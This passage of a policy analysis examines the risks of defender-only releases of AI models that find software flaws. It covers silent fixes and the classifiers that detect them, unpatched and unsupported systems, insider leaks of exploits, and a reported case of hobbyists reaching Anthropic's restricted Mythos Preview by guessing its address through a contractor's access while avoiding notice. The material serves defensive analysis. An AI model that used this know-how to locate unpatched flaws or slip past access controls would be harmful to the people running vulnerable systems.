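Projects fix flaws silently partly to avoid helping attackers. Hasan and colleagues note that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend leaving the flaw out of the commit message. In their Java data, 361 of the 832 fixes (43%) were silent, which they define as having no public link to any information about the flaw. About a fifth of the projects published some fixes silently and others openly, and these projects accounted for 59% of the flaws.

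Linux fixes also go unnoticed because there are so many of them. On 25 April alone, kernel developers published severity scores for 168 flaws, and Copy Fail's 7.8 did not stand out because scores went as high as 9.8. In a 4 May post, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the security team's job is to get a bug fixed and merged into mainline as fast as possible, and that its role ends there. The team makes no announcements, even about a flaw it knows to be serious. A separate group of volunteers assigns catalogue numbers, usually a month or so after the fix appears in a release, and copies the commit message into the entry. When a critic called the resulting descriptions appalling, Kroah-Hartman agreed that some were horrid but said there was no other way to start at the kernel's scale.

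Fixing a vulnerability silently also hides the fix from defenders. The fix for Copy Fail had been in mainline for four weeks when Theori disclosed the vulnerability publicly, and the major distributions began shipping the fix only after that.

### Finding the security fixes among ordinary commits

An attacker has to notice a silent fix before exploiting the flaw it reveals. Researchers have built classifiers to detect these fixes, mostly to help defenders. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models on them. The models had between 125 million and 80 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns.

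Precision is the share of flagged commits that are security fixes, and recall is the share of security fixes that the model flags. The F1 score combines them and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Loose and colleagues also measured how many fixes a model misses when it is allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of ordinary commits. The table gives their results for CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, on C and C++ code. The middle columns show results when the model had trained on other commits from the same projects, and the last two show results on projects that were new to it.

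| What the model reads | F1, familiar projects | Fixes missed | F1, new projects | Fixes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.88 | 39% | 0.76 | 69% |
| Message only | 0.86 | 47% | 0.77 | 67% |
| Code only | 0.64 | 85% | 0.53 | 99% |

The model identifies security fixes almost as well from the commit message alone as from the whole commit, so it mostly recognises how people write about such fixes. A neutral message removes those cues. Larger models do better from code alone, but with the same limit on false alarms, every trained model missed at least 80% of the fixes in new projects.

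Some of these misses are labeling errors in the data. Two security experts checked a sample of the commits and found that only 29% of the "security fixes" without a catalogue number fixed something an attacker could plausibly exploit. On the cleaner data, where about 92% of the labels were right, the models still missed most fixes. In many of those cases, the changed lines contained no familiar sign of a security problem, and the evidence was probably elsewhere in the program.

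A classifier that finds only 20% of security fixes may be enough for an attacker, though a software distribution relying on it would miss the other 80%. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025) includes a test set of 1,689 security fixes and 26,468 other commits. On that set, a classifier that caught 20% of the fixes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other commits would flag about 338 real fixes and 132 false alarms, a precision of 72%. Fixes are rarer in real projects. If one commit in 200 were a security fix, precision would fall to about 17%, but the attacker could use a stronger model to check every flagged commit and discard the false alarms.

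Apparent false alarms can also be valuable. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) tested the detector VPFinder on openEuler, a Linux distribution, where it had no bug reports to use. Its scores were low, though its F1 was 0.145 higher than the comparison method's. But three commits first counted as false alarms turned out to fix real memory errors that had catalogue numbers.

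These classifiers are also weaker than the systems an attacker can now rent or download. Most classify a commit by reading it, without exploring the rest of the program or running anything. Their poor results from code alone are therefore weak evidence of how long a neutral commit message would delay an attacker with a model like GLM 5.3, which identified without help the Firefox fixes it attacked.

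### Ways to hide a fix, and what they cost

The most thorough protection is a private branch, where a small group writes and reviews the fix and keeps it unpublished until the release. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has long handled its most serious flaws privately, while minor fixes go straight into its public code. A private branch would eliminate the 19 days that a typical Firefox fix spends in public code before its release.

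Linux developers reject this approach. Kroah-Hartman argues that the people responsible for the code must fix it, and that leaving repairs to a tiny group doesn't scale and makes security worse overall. Dirty Frag partly supports him, since the ESP fix that shipped was Chen's second approach, posted for public review, and not Kim's original patch. But Fragnesia also got through public review.

Browser makers hide parts of the fix instead. Firefox's developers normally hold back the tests for serious flaws until after the release, and Chromium's keep the bug report closed until most users have had time to update. This lets the usual reviewers see the code, but for a while the public tests don't guard against the mistake coming back. It probably delays attackers less than it used to, because Mythos Preview needed neither the tests nor the bug reports for most of the Firefox flaws it was given.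 Removing comments from the code helps even less, since it barely changed the classifiers' scores in the experiments by Loose and colleagues.

A project can also finish a fix and wait to commit it until just before a release, as Firefox's developers sometimes do. Attackers then have fewer days to study the fix, but the project has less time to discover whether it breaks something. If a project always does this, its last commits before a release become the obvious place for attackers to look for flaws.

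Projects can shorten a later part of the delay by giving distributions prior notice. OpenSSL does this for serious flaws, so that operating-system makers can have packages ready on release day. Linux leaves it to whoever reported the flaw, and its documentation discourages them from contacting the linux-distros mailing list before a fix exists. Kroah-Hartman would prefer that they never contact it at all. In a post quoted in *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, he says the kernel team isn't allowed to warn anyone early because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. He adds that legal and government agencies accept no other policy.

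Advance notice also helps only if someone acts on it. A researcher reported another kernel flaw to the linux-distros list on 18 March, and the two distributions that had volunteered to keep such cases moving, Gentoo and Amazon, both lost track of it. It was still unresolved on the list long after the 14-day maximum embargo had passed. James explained in May that Gentoo's security team was down to one person, and that the kernel's process makes it hard to tell whether a fix is already on its way. A fast distribution may not need much notice. AlmaLinux had test kernels available on the day Dirty Frag became public.

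The alternative is to label the fix as a security fix from the start. iTnews reports that Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation is tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, on the assumption that others can find it just as easily. The kernel's rules now treat bugs found with AI as public. Greg Dahlman, another participant in the debate, objects that AI has made finding flaws much easier without speeding up repairs to match, and that shorter embargoes won't change that.

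In the Java data, 22% of the dated updates for openly described flaws came before the database entry, compared with 11% for silent fixes. Openness might help users update sooner, but it can't explain much of this difference, because most developers were doing routine maintenance. When Hasan and colleagues read a sample of the discussions behind the updates, they found that only 7% mentioned the flaw.

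Routine updates deliver a fix whether or not it is silent, because nobody has to know that the fix matters. Dependabot is a tool that automatically proposes new library versions. Projects that had set it up to do this for every new version took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a repaired release, compared with 110.6 days for projects with no sign of the tool. Better-run projects may be more likely to set it up this way, which would exaggerate its effect. Only 8.5% of the updates came from projects that had set it up this way.

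## Software that is patched late or never

Automatic updates help only if someone has written a fix and the machine can install it. Many owners install fixes weeks late. Others can't install a fix because the maker has ended support, the device can't take updates, or nobody maintains the code. Their machines are still vulnerable when the effective window ends, however long it was.

### Weeks to install a fix

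The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations have good reason to fix these flaws first, but Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that they are slow to do so. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that their scanners found, down from 38% a year earlier. They left 16% entirely unfixed and fixed the rest on only some machines. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

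A full fix covers every affected machine in the organisation, so one forgotten server can delay it for weeks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, apparently counting each machine separately. (Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied some of Verizon's data.) Both figures can be right, since a company may repair most of its machines in the second week and the last one, which may be all an attacker needs, in the seventh.

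Verizon also measured what share of instances (one flaw on one machine each) remained unpatched over time. After 7 days, between 60% and 70% were still unpatched in every year since 2022. In 2025, 35% were unpatched after 28 days, and the share eventually levelled off at 9%, or about 47 million instances that nobody seems likely to fix soon. At that pace, if a fix came out four weeks before a model's general release, about a third of the affected machines would still be unpatched on release day.

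Defender-only programmes depend on owners installing fixes before attacks begin. In 2025, owners had fixed 12% of vulnerable instances before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 17% in 2024. The share fell because the total number of instances grew by 78%, while the number fixed early grew by 30%. The 12% figure understates how promptly owners patch, because some of the flaws had no fix until attackers were already using them. These figures predate Project Glasswing and the record Patch Tuesdays that followed, so the patching load has probably grown since.

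Attackers keep using flaws for years after they become public. Verizon looked at 991 catalogued flaws with detectable attacks in the previous 12 months. Nearly half were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those had been public since before 2024.

### Products past support

The largest group of computers past support runs Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting on 14 October 2025. A month later, Windows 10 still had 42.7% of Windows desktops, according to StatCounter data in TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*. Its share had fallen to 25.2% by October 2026, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). StatCounter estimates these shares from visits to a sample of websites by both home and business computers. Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking company devices, found Windows 10 on 16.9% of its customers' Windows machines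 in July (Libeer, 2026, *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*).

Most of these machines can still get fixes. Microsoft offers extended security updates, which private users can receive until 12 October 2027. Windows Latest (2026) reports that roughly 17% of PCs run Windows 10, with about 14% of all PCs receiving these updates and about 2% running Windows 10 without them.

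Libeer reports an average of 1,903 known flaws on a Windows 10 machine and 652 on a Windows 11 machine. The Windows 10 figure is hard to reconcile with so many machines receiving extended updates, unless Lansweeper counts flaws that those updates have already fixed. Judging by the Windows 11 figure, many owners of supported machines seem to be far behind on updates too.

Unsupported network devices are fewer but easier to attack. Firewalls, routers and the gateways employees use to log in from home face the internet, so attackers can reach them directly. State-backed attackers use such devices to enter networks and stay there, according to a US-British fact sheet published on IC3, the FBI's site for reporting internet crime.

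In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, under Binding Operational Directive 26-02. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months to list the devices, and have a year to replace those already past support and 18 months to replace the rest. An agency can therefore obey the order and still be running an unsupported router ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

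### How a fix exposes older versions

Old and new versions of a product usually share code. If the maker fixes only the new version, an attacker can find the flaw by patch diffing and then check whether the old version has it too. If it does, the attacker has an n-day whose patch gap never closes.

In 2017 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, showed that comparing versions of Windows could reveal flaws in the older ones. He looked for places where Windows 10 cleared a block of memory before using it but Windows 7 or 8.1 did not. In some of these places, the older versions could leak leftover kernel data to an ordinary program, a flaw Microsoft had fixed only in Windows 10. Microsoft still supported Windows 7 and 8.1 at the time, so it fixed the flaws after Jurczyk reported them. It has since stopped supporting both versions, and the same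 method could now find flaws in them that Microsoft will never fix.

Vendors sometimes fix a flaw by deleting the faulty component. In October 2025, Microsoft removed a modem driver that had come with Windows for two decades, after attacks on it (Krebs on Security, 2025). Anyone can see that the driver is gone without decompiling the update. Machines that stopped receiving updates before then keep the driver until their owners delete it.

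Defender-only programmes make this exposure worse. A flaw that Glasswing or Daybreak participants get fixed in a current product may also exist in an older one. The owner of the older product can then be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaw.

### Devices and components that nobody repairs

Some devices are hard to update even while their makers still issue fixes. Xiao and colleagues point out that owners of industrial controllers and medical devices may have to wait for scheduled maintenance, or for a manufacturer that controls the firmware (the software built into the device). Other equipment can't take ordinary security updates. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, relays a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that weaknesses in essential infrastructure could cause more outages.

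Outdated software often runs on hardware that could support a newer version. In Lansweeper's data, only 2.8% of Windows 10 machines can't run Windows 11, which is less than half a percent of all Windows machines in the sample. Healthcare and pharmaceutical companies have one of the highest shares of Windows 10, at 23%, but only 1.1% of those machines are too old to upgrade. These figures probably understate the difficulty of upgrading, because a scanner's manufacturer may have certified it with only one version of Windows, and the hospital can't simply install another.

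Factories have more of this old software than offices do. Libeer cites a survey by the security company TXOne in which six in ten European industrial operators said old Windows versions made up at least half of their industrial systems. In the same survey, 43% had suffered a security incident on those systems in the past year.

No one is responsible for repairing an abandoned open-source component or warning its users, although anyone can repair it. In 2025 the security company Edera found a flaw in async-tar, a library for unpacking archive files, and in several forks (copies adapted by other developers). The most popular fork, tokio-tar, had more than five million downloads and no active maintainer. Edera wrote patches, then tracked down and privately told the people behind other forks and some of the larger programs that used the code. It published the flaw after about 60 days, when tokio-tar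 was still unrepaired. Developers who relied on tokio-tar had to repair it themselves or switch to another library, which they could do only if they knew their program used it.

### Whom to tell about a flaw that nobody will fix

Someone who uses AI to find a flaw in unsupported software should still tell the maker, which may fix it anyway. In 2019, five years after ending support for Windows XP, Microsoft issued a fix for a flaw in its remote desktop service because the flaw could have let an attack spread from one machine to the next. If the maker refuses or no longer exists, the finder can publish the flaw, tell only the operators, or stay silent.

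Publishing a flaw ends its effective window at once, because attackers who might never have found it now know about it. But publication also reaches owners whom nobody could have contacted individually. Whether they benefit depends on how quickly they can act. Deleting an unused modem driver takes minutes, while replacing a factory's control system can take years.

Telling only the operators gives them time to isolate or replace the equipment before most attackers know about the flaw. This could work for a power-grid controller with 30 known customers, but not for a home router sold in shops, because nobody has a list of the buyers. Any operator might also leak the finding, and there would be no patch to release in response.

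If the finder stays silent, attackers have to discover the flaw themselves, but the owners have no new reason to replace the equipment, which may run for another decade. As capable models spread, someone else becomes more likely to find the flaw in that time.

The usual disclosure deadlines fit this situation poorly. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure, has a long-standing policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. In 2021 Google's Project Zero settled on giving makers 90 days to produce a fix. If a maker met that deadline, Project Zero would wait another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users could install the fix. The threat of publication puts pressure on makers, but an abandoned product has no maker to pressure. Even for supported products 30 days is short, given that 35% of the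 instances in Verizon's data were still open after 28 days.

Anthropic publishes a hash of an unfixed flaw, which keeps the details from attackers but gives owners nothing to act on. But a warning can be useful without describing a flaw. In its directive, for example, CISA tells agencies to remove devices because their makers no longer support them, and the directive doesn't reveal any specific flaw to attackers. A finder could also announce that a product is unsafe and should be disconnected, without saying why. Such an announcement helps attackers more than it used to, because they can now use a model to search the named product for flaws.

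Edera's approach of telling the most important users first and publishing later seems the best compromise when those users are easy to identify. For a mass-market device with no fix, a warning without technical details is probably better if owners can disconnect the device.

### Defending a machine without a patch

When an upgrade isn't yet feasible, Microsoft recommends strict access controls and network segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. These measures suit a hospital scanner or a production line that can work without the internet. They are little help for an unsupported firewall or remote-access gateway, which must be reachable from the internet to work, so CISA has good reason to order replacement instead.

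Filtering rules can protect a device that has to stay connected. Another machine in front of the device inspects incoming traffic and blocks anything that resembles a known attack. Whoever writes the rule needs the finding, and an attacker who obtains the rule may be able to work out the flaw from it, as with a patch. A filter can also miss variations of the attack, as can a repair that stops only the original exploit.

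Owners can also block another step that an attack depends on. The Windows kernel exploits that Mythos Preview wrote, for example, work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Allow-listing, which lets a machine run only approved programs, could therefore stop an attacker before they can use the kernel flaw. In a contributed article in The Hacker News, an engineer at Picus Security, which sells tests of such defences, recommends checking each step separately. The engineer estimates that owners can safely try real exploits on only 10% to 15% of their systems. The fragile, business-critical systems that most need this protection are among those too risky to test live.

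A third party can sometimes supply the missing fix. ACROS Security, a Slovenian company, does this through 0patch, which uses small patches that change a program in memory while it runs. The company has promised to cover Windows 10 until at least 2030, though it concentrates on the flaws it considers most dangerous. Owners have to trust an outsider to alter their software, and the method fails on devices that accept only code signed by the manufacturer. Anyone can publish a repaired fork of an open-source component, but developers whose programs contain the original still have to adopt the fork.

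Replacing equipment solves the problem of missing fixes until the new equipment also loses support. It can be expensive, particularly for shops and warehouses. Lansweeper found that 7.8% of the Windows 10 machines in its consumer and retail group would need new hardware to run Windows 11, nearly three times the overall rate. PC sales fell by more than 20% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and WinFuture expects this to slow the move away from Windows 10.

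### Whether more time would help

A longer defender-only window may seem pointless if an owner is never going to install a fix. Verizon's figures partly support this argument, because the share of open instances levelled off at 9% instead of continuing towards zero. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reports that Windows 10 lost hardly any users between March and August 2026, a period that includes the first months of Project Glasswing. CISA also allows 18 months for replacing network equipment, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected rivals to catch up.

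A delay can still protect a machine that never receives a fix, because attackers go without the restricted model for longer. Some old equipment also goes out of use during the delay. Windows 10's share fell by more than 17 percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026, even though it stopped falling for a time in the middle of that period.

Defenders spend the window publishing fixes for current products, and those fixes can reveal flaws in the old ones. A longer window could therefore expose more flaws in an old machine that stays connected and unprotected, before the model is released. The extra months are much more useful if the owner spends them isolating or replacing the machine, which first requires knowing that it exists. Federal agencies had until May 2026 to finish an inventory of such machines among their network equipment.

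## Leaks by insiders at recipient organisations

Until a fix appears, attackers have no patch to study, so they have to find the flaw independently, steal the finding, or get it from someone working on it. Far more people may work on a finding than have access to the model that produced it.

### Who sees a finding

Suppose a bank's security team uses a restricted model to search the bank's payment software and finds a flaw. The engineer who ran the search has the model's full output, including any exploit it wrote. A colleague reruns the proof of concept to confirm the result. The developer who writes the fix needs to know where the flaw is, what causes it and how to trigger it to check the repair. Reviewers and testers need almost as much detail. Managers only need to know which product has the flaw, how serious it is and when the fix will be ready, but they can often open the ticket that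 contains the other details.

If the flaw is in a component the bank bought, the bank also has to tell the supplier, and more engineers and managers learn of it there. Contractors may do any of these jobs. Administrators of the ticket system and its backups can read the finding even if they have no part in the repair.

Any of these people could sell the finding. They could also share it for free without permission, as an engineer might to warn a friend at another company, or carelessly paste it into the wrong chat. Access to the model can leak in the same ways, and someone working for a contractor was involved in the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. The motive matters for prevention because the threat of prison may deter a seller but not someone who doesn't realise they are leaking.

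### Eight exploit components for a Russian broker

The best-documented sale by an insider was at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence company L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws and writes exploits for the US government and its allies, so it isn't a defender in the sense of Glasswing or Daybreak. But it also had to trust employees with secrets that outsiders would pay for.

Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury has identified the broker as Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, a newsletter article that draws on the court papers, describes the sales. Williams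 first contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a contract for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract was for $2 million. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and the rest over time if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code to a portable drive and moved it to a personal computer, where he removed anything that pointed to him or the company. He then sent it to the broker through encrypted channels, and none of these steps set off a security alert.

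In October 2024, 30 months after the first contract, Trenchant learned from the FBI that a foreign broker had some of its tools. It opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had improperly accessed the internet from an air-gapped device. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, and the company then fired him. He later heard from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits, which he denies doing. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate was blamed for what Williams had done.

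Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, when he already knew the FBI was investigating. He confessed that August after agents showed him their evidence. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reports that the court later set his total restitution at $11.3 million, although prosecutors had asked for $35 million. The $35 million figure started as Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth, so it is a rough measure of the damage.

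For defender-only releases, the most worrying part of the Trenchant case is that the insider went unnoticed for 30 months. An insider who goes unnoticed for that long could sell findings throughout the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected rivals to need to catch up, and the developer would learn of it only afterwards. Trenchant also had an air gap and a small group of customers, which is probably more protection than most hospitals or open-source projects can give a finding.

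### Where stolen exploits end up

Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to a Treasury statement quoted in The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US to Russian 0day*. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and later sold at least one more tool. The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero's owner and a Russian believed to belong to Trickbot, a gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. The public record doesn't show who ultimately used the tools, or against whom.

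Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, raises some of the same questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use by three groups in one year. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had the whole kit and were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

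Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers think Coruna may have begun as an American tool. The fluent English comments in its code are weak evidence for this. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, is confident that the author of Coruna's kernel exploits also wrote those used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it uncovered in 2023. This connects the two sets of tools but doesn't identify the author's employer.

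The connection between Coruna and Williams's thefts is unproven. The dates allow for him having sold it, since the newest iPhone software that the kit attacks is from December 2023, in the middle of his sales. But the court records don't specify what he sold, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. Its first known user was the surveillance company's customer, not a Russian group.

Whatever its origin, Coruna shows how long an exploit can remain useful after its first owner loses control of it. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes criminals who buy online advertisements that lead to pages carrying Coruna and newer kits. Loading one of these pages is enough to infect a vulnerable iPhone. Between May and November 2026, the researchers linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, which targeted over 47 countries. Coruna doesn't work on current iPhone software,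 and in January 2024 Apple fixed the newest browser flaw it exploits, but it can still infect phones that people haven't updated.

### The Remote Desktop leak of 2012

Microsoft has run something like a defender-only release since 2008. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that they can write rules that detect attacks. Van Horenbeeck (2012) of Microsoft writes that before MAPP, these protections appeared hours or days after the patch, but that they are now usually ready at the same time.

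On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days a proof of concept appeared on a Chinese website, and it matched material Microsoft had given to MAPP partners. The code could crash a machine but not take it over. After an investigation, Microsoft concluded that the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it from MAPP. Microsoft also tightened its controls from the May release onwards, according to its *MAPP Update*.

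The patch was already public, so the leaked code only saved attackers the work of patch diffing. Models now do much of that work, so a similar leak would save attackers less unless it came well before the patch.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The suspected leak of 2025, if it happened, came before the patch. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May, the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Members received proof-of-concept exploits as well as descriptions of flaws. According to ProPublica, Microsoft found that Chinese hackers were attacking SharePoint servers by 7 July. Microsoft released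 the patch the next day.

The patch only partly closed the flaws. Attackers got into US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies before Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). The security company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems, Cyber Security News reports.

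Childs bases his belief that someone leaked the MAPP material on the timing, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. If someone leaked the first notice immediately, attackers had 13 days to prepare. The timing suggests a MAPP leak but doesn't rule out other explanations. Microsoft's own staff and the contest's organisers had known about the flaw since May and could have leaked it, or attackers could have rediscovered it.

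A leak would also explain only part of the damage, because from 8 July anyone could study the incomplete patch and look for what it had missed. The US Department of Energy, for example, says the attacks began to affect it on 18 July, ten days after the patch. By then, attackers could have learned as much from the patch as from an insider.

Microsoft investigated whether there had been a leak, but news reports from that August don't record a finding against any partner. Since July 2025 it has nonetheless limited early access to flaw notifications for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). These countries include China, which had about a dozen companies in MAPP. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports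 that the affected companies now get a general written description when the patch comes out, but no proof of concept.

In 2012 Microsoft expelled one company after investigating it, while in 2025 it restricted a whole group without publicly accusing any member. Restricting the group makes sense if the worry is the law that requires flaws to be reported to the government. An employee who obeys that law may be breaking a contract with Microsoft but isn't stealing, and Microsoft may never be able to tell what happened to the report. Group restrictions also cut off honest companies. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, says that two of the industry's oldest firms, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, were reasonable partners for Microsoft to choose if they weren't under sanctions. The same article cites Qi An Xin, another MAPP member,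 as an example of a Chinese security company with ties to offensive hacking.

### What a sale pays

Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025. His contracts with the broker promised him over $4 million, but the court papers confirm only about $1.3 million in payments. Each of the two charges he admitted carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen*.

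As a rough calculation, suppose a seller expects to receive the full $4 million and would have to pay $11.3 million if caught. Leaving aside prison and lost salary, the sale is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 4 / 11.3, or about 35%. If the seller expects only the confirmed $1.3 million, the limit falls to about 12%. A harsher sentence therefore does little to deter someone who is sure they won't be caught, and the man overseeing the leak inquiry had some reason to believe he wouldn't be.

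People also don't always calculate like this. Prosecutors said Williams wanted a better lifestyle and a bigger home, while his lawyer and family said he was depressed and had money troubles. Williams also claimed he sold only the tools he thought were "least likely to create harm", which suggests that insiders may find ways to justify a sale to themselves.

The price of a finding also depends on how long it will stay useful. A broker that pays in instalments while the code works will pay little for a flaw that Microsoft will patch in two weeks. A flaw that will go unfixed for months should be worth much more, and so should one in a product its maker no longer supports. Many findings from Glasswing and Daybreak have not yet been fixed.

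An employee with access to a restricted model could also make exploits on the employer's account and sell them, whereas Williams had to steal finished tools. His contracts averaged about $500,000 each, while OpenAI's cyber model produced Linux kernel exploits for roughly $1,280 apiece, though these figures are for different kinds of product. Exploit prices should fall as attackers get comparable models, so the temptation to sell is probably strongest early in the defender-only window.

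### Controls and what they cost defenders

One precaution is to give people only the findings they need for their work. Williams had access to all of Trenchant's products, which a general manager hardly needs. Under a stricter rule he could still have sold something, but probably not eight components. The drawback is that fewer people check the repair or notice the same mistake elsewhere in the company's software.

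Logs show who opened a finding or copied it to a drive. They help only if someone reviews them, and that person shouldn't report to a possible suspect. They also have to go back far enough. Anthropic keeps 30 days of Mythos traffic by default, which wouldn't help investigate a leak discovered after 30 months. Monitoring also takes security staff's time and can direct suspicion at the wrong person, as may have happened to the employee Trenchant fired.

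A developer can instead tell recipients less, or tell them later. Microsoft now gives MAPP's lowest tier general information six hours before the monthly update. The next tier, which excludes companies that fall under mandatory disclosure laws, gets guidance 24 hours ahead. More experienced partners get five days' notice. Shorter notice gives insiders less time to leak anything useful, but it also gives security companies less time to write and test detection rules. If the rules come late, customers who haven't installed the patch are exposed in the meantime. That risk has grown now that models can turn patches into exploits within hours. Security companies can also use AI to write rules faster, which makes up for some of the lost time.

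Reducing the detail works less well for software maintainers. A security company may be able to write a rough rule from a general description, but a maintainer can't fix a flaw without knowing where it is. Glasswing and Daybreak therefore can't rely on this control as much as MAPP does.

Contracts are cheap and give a developer grounds to remove a partner. They have more influence on a company that values its place in the programme than on an employee who wants money. Expelling a company also removes early protection from its customers, who did nothing wrong. Strict confidentiality can slow repairs, because a partner that finds a flaw in someone else's software may not be free to tell the people who can fix it. Anthropic's loosened Glasswing agreements avoid this problem but put more people in a position to leak.

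## Stolen, shared and resold access to restricted models

Insiders can also let outsiders use the model itself. In April 2026, a group of hobbyists were reportedly able to use Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced it.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to Gizmodo, a member of the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

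The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for unreleased AI models, using bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left public. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg at length, recounts how the source said the group got in. The source had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group then guessed Mythos Preview's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several developers train AI, had exposed details of that format.

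The source said the group wanted to play with new models and meant no harm. Its members had run no cybersecurity prompts and had built simple websites instead, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The environment was a contractor's development system, separate from the systems that paying customers use, according to an AFP story summarised in Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model. The claims that the group guessed the address, used the model harmlessly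 and had access to other models come only from one person, who feared reprisals and had reason to make the episode sound innocent. Anthropic could check the claim about prompts if it has the logs, but it doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group had then had access for at least 14 days, which suggests that Anthropic either hadn't noticed or hadn't managed to shut it out. If the source told the truth, the episode didn't harm defenders, because nobody used the model to look for flaws. But Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a security chief who thought that hostile groups probably had the model too. This is speculation, though anyone with the Mercor data and a similar login could have made the same guess as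 the group.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to reliance on vendor environments instead of technical controls. If the source's account is right, the contractor's system checked whether someone was allowed to use Anthropic's models, but not whether they were allowed to use Mythos. A separate list of permitted users for each model would have kept the group out even if it had the right address.

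### How outsiders get an account

The simplest way to get access to a restricted model is to steal a login. Programs log in with API keys, which developers sometimes leave in files on publicly accessible servers. People log in with a password and perhaps a second check, and their browser then stores a session token, a temporary pass that it sends with every request. Until the token expires, a thief who copies it can use the account without the password or the second check.

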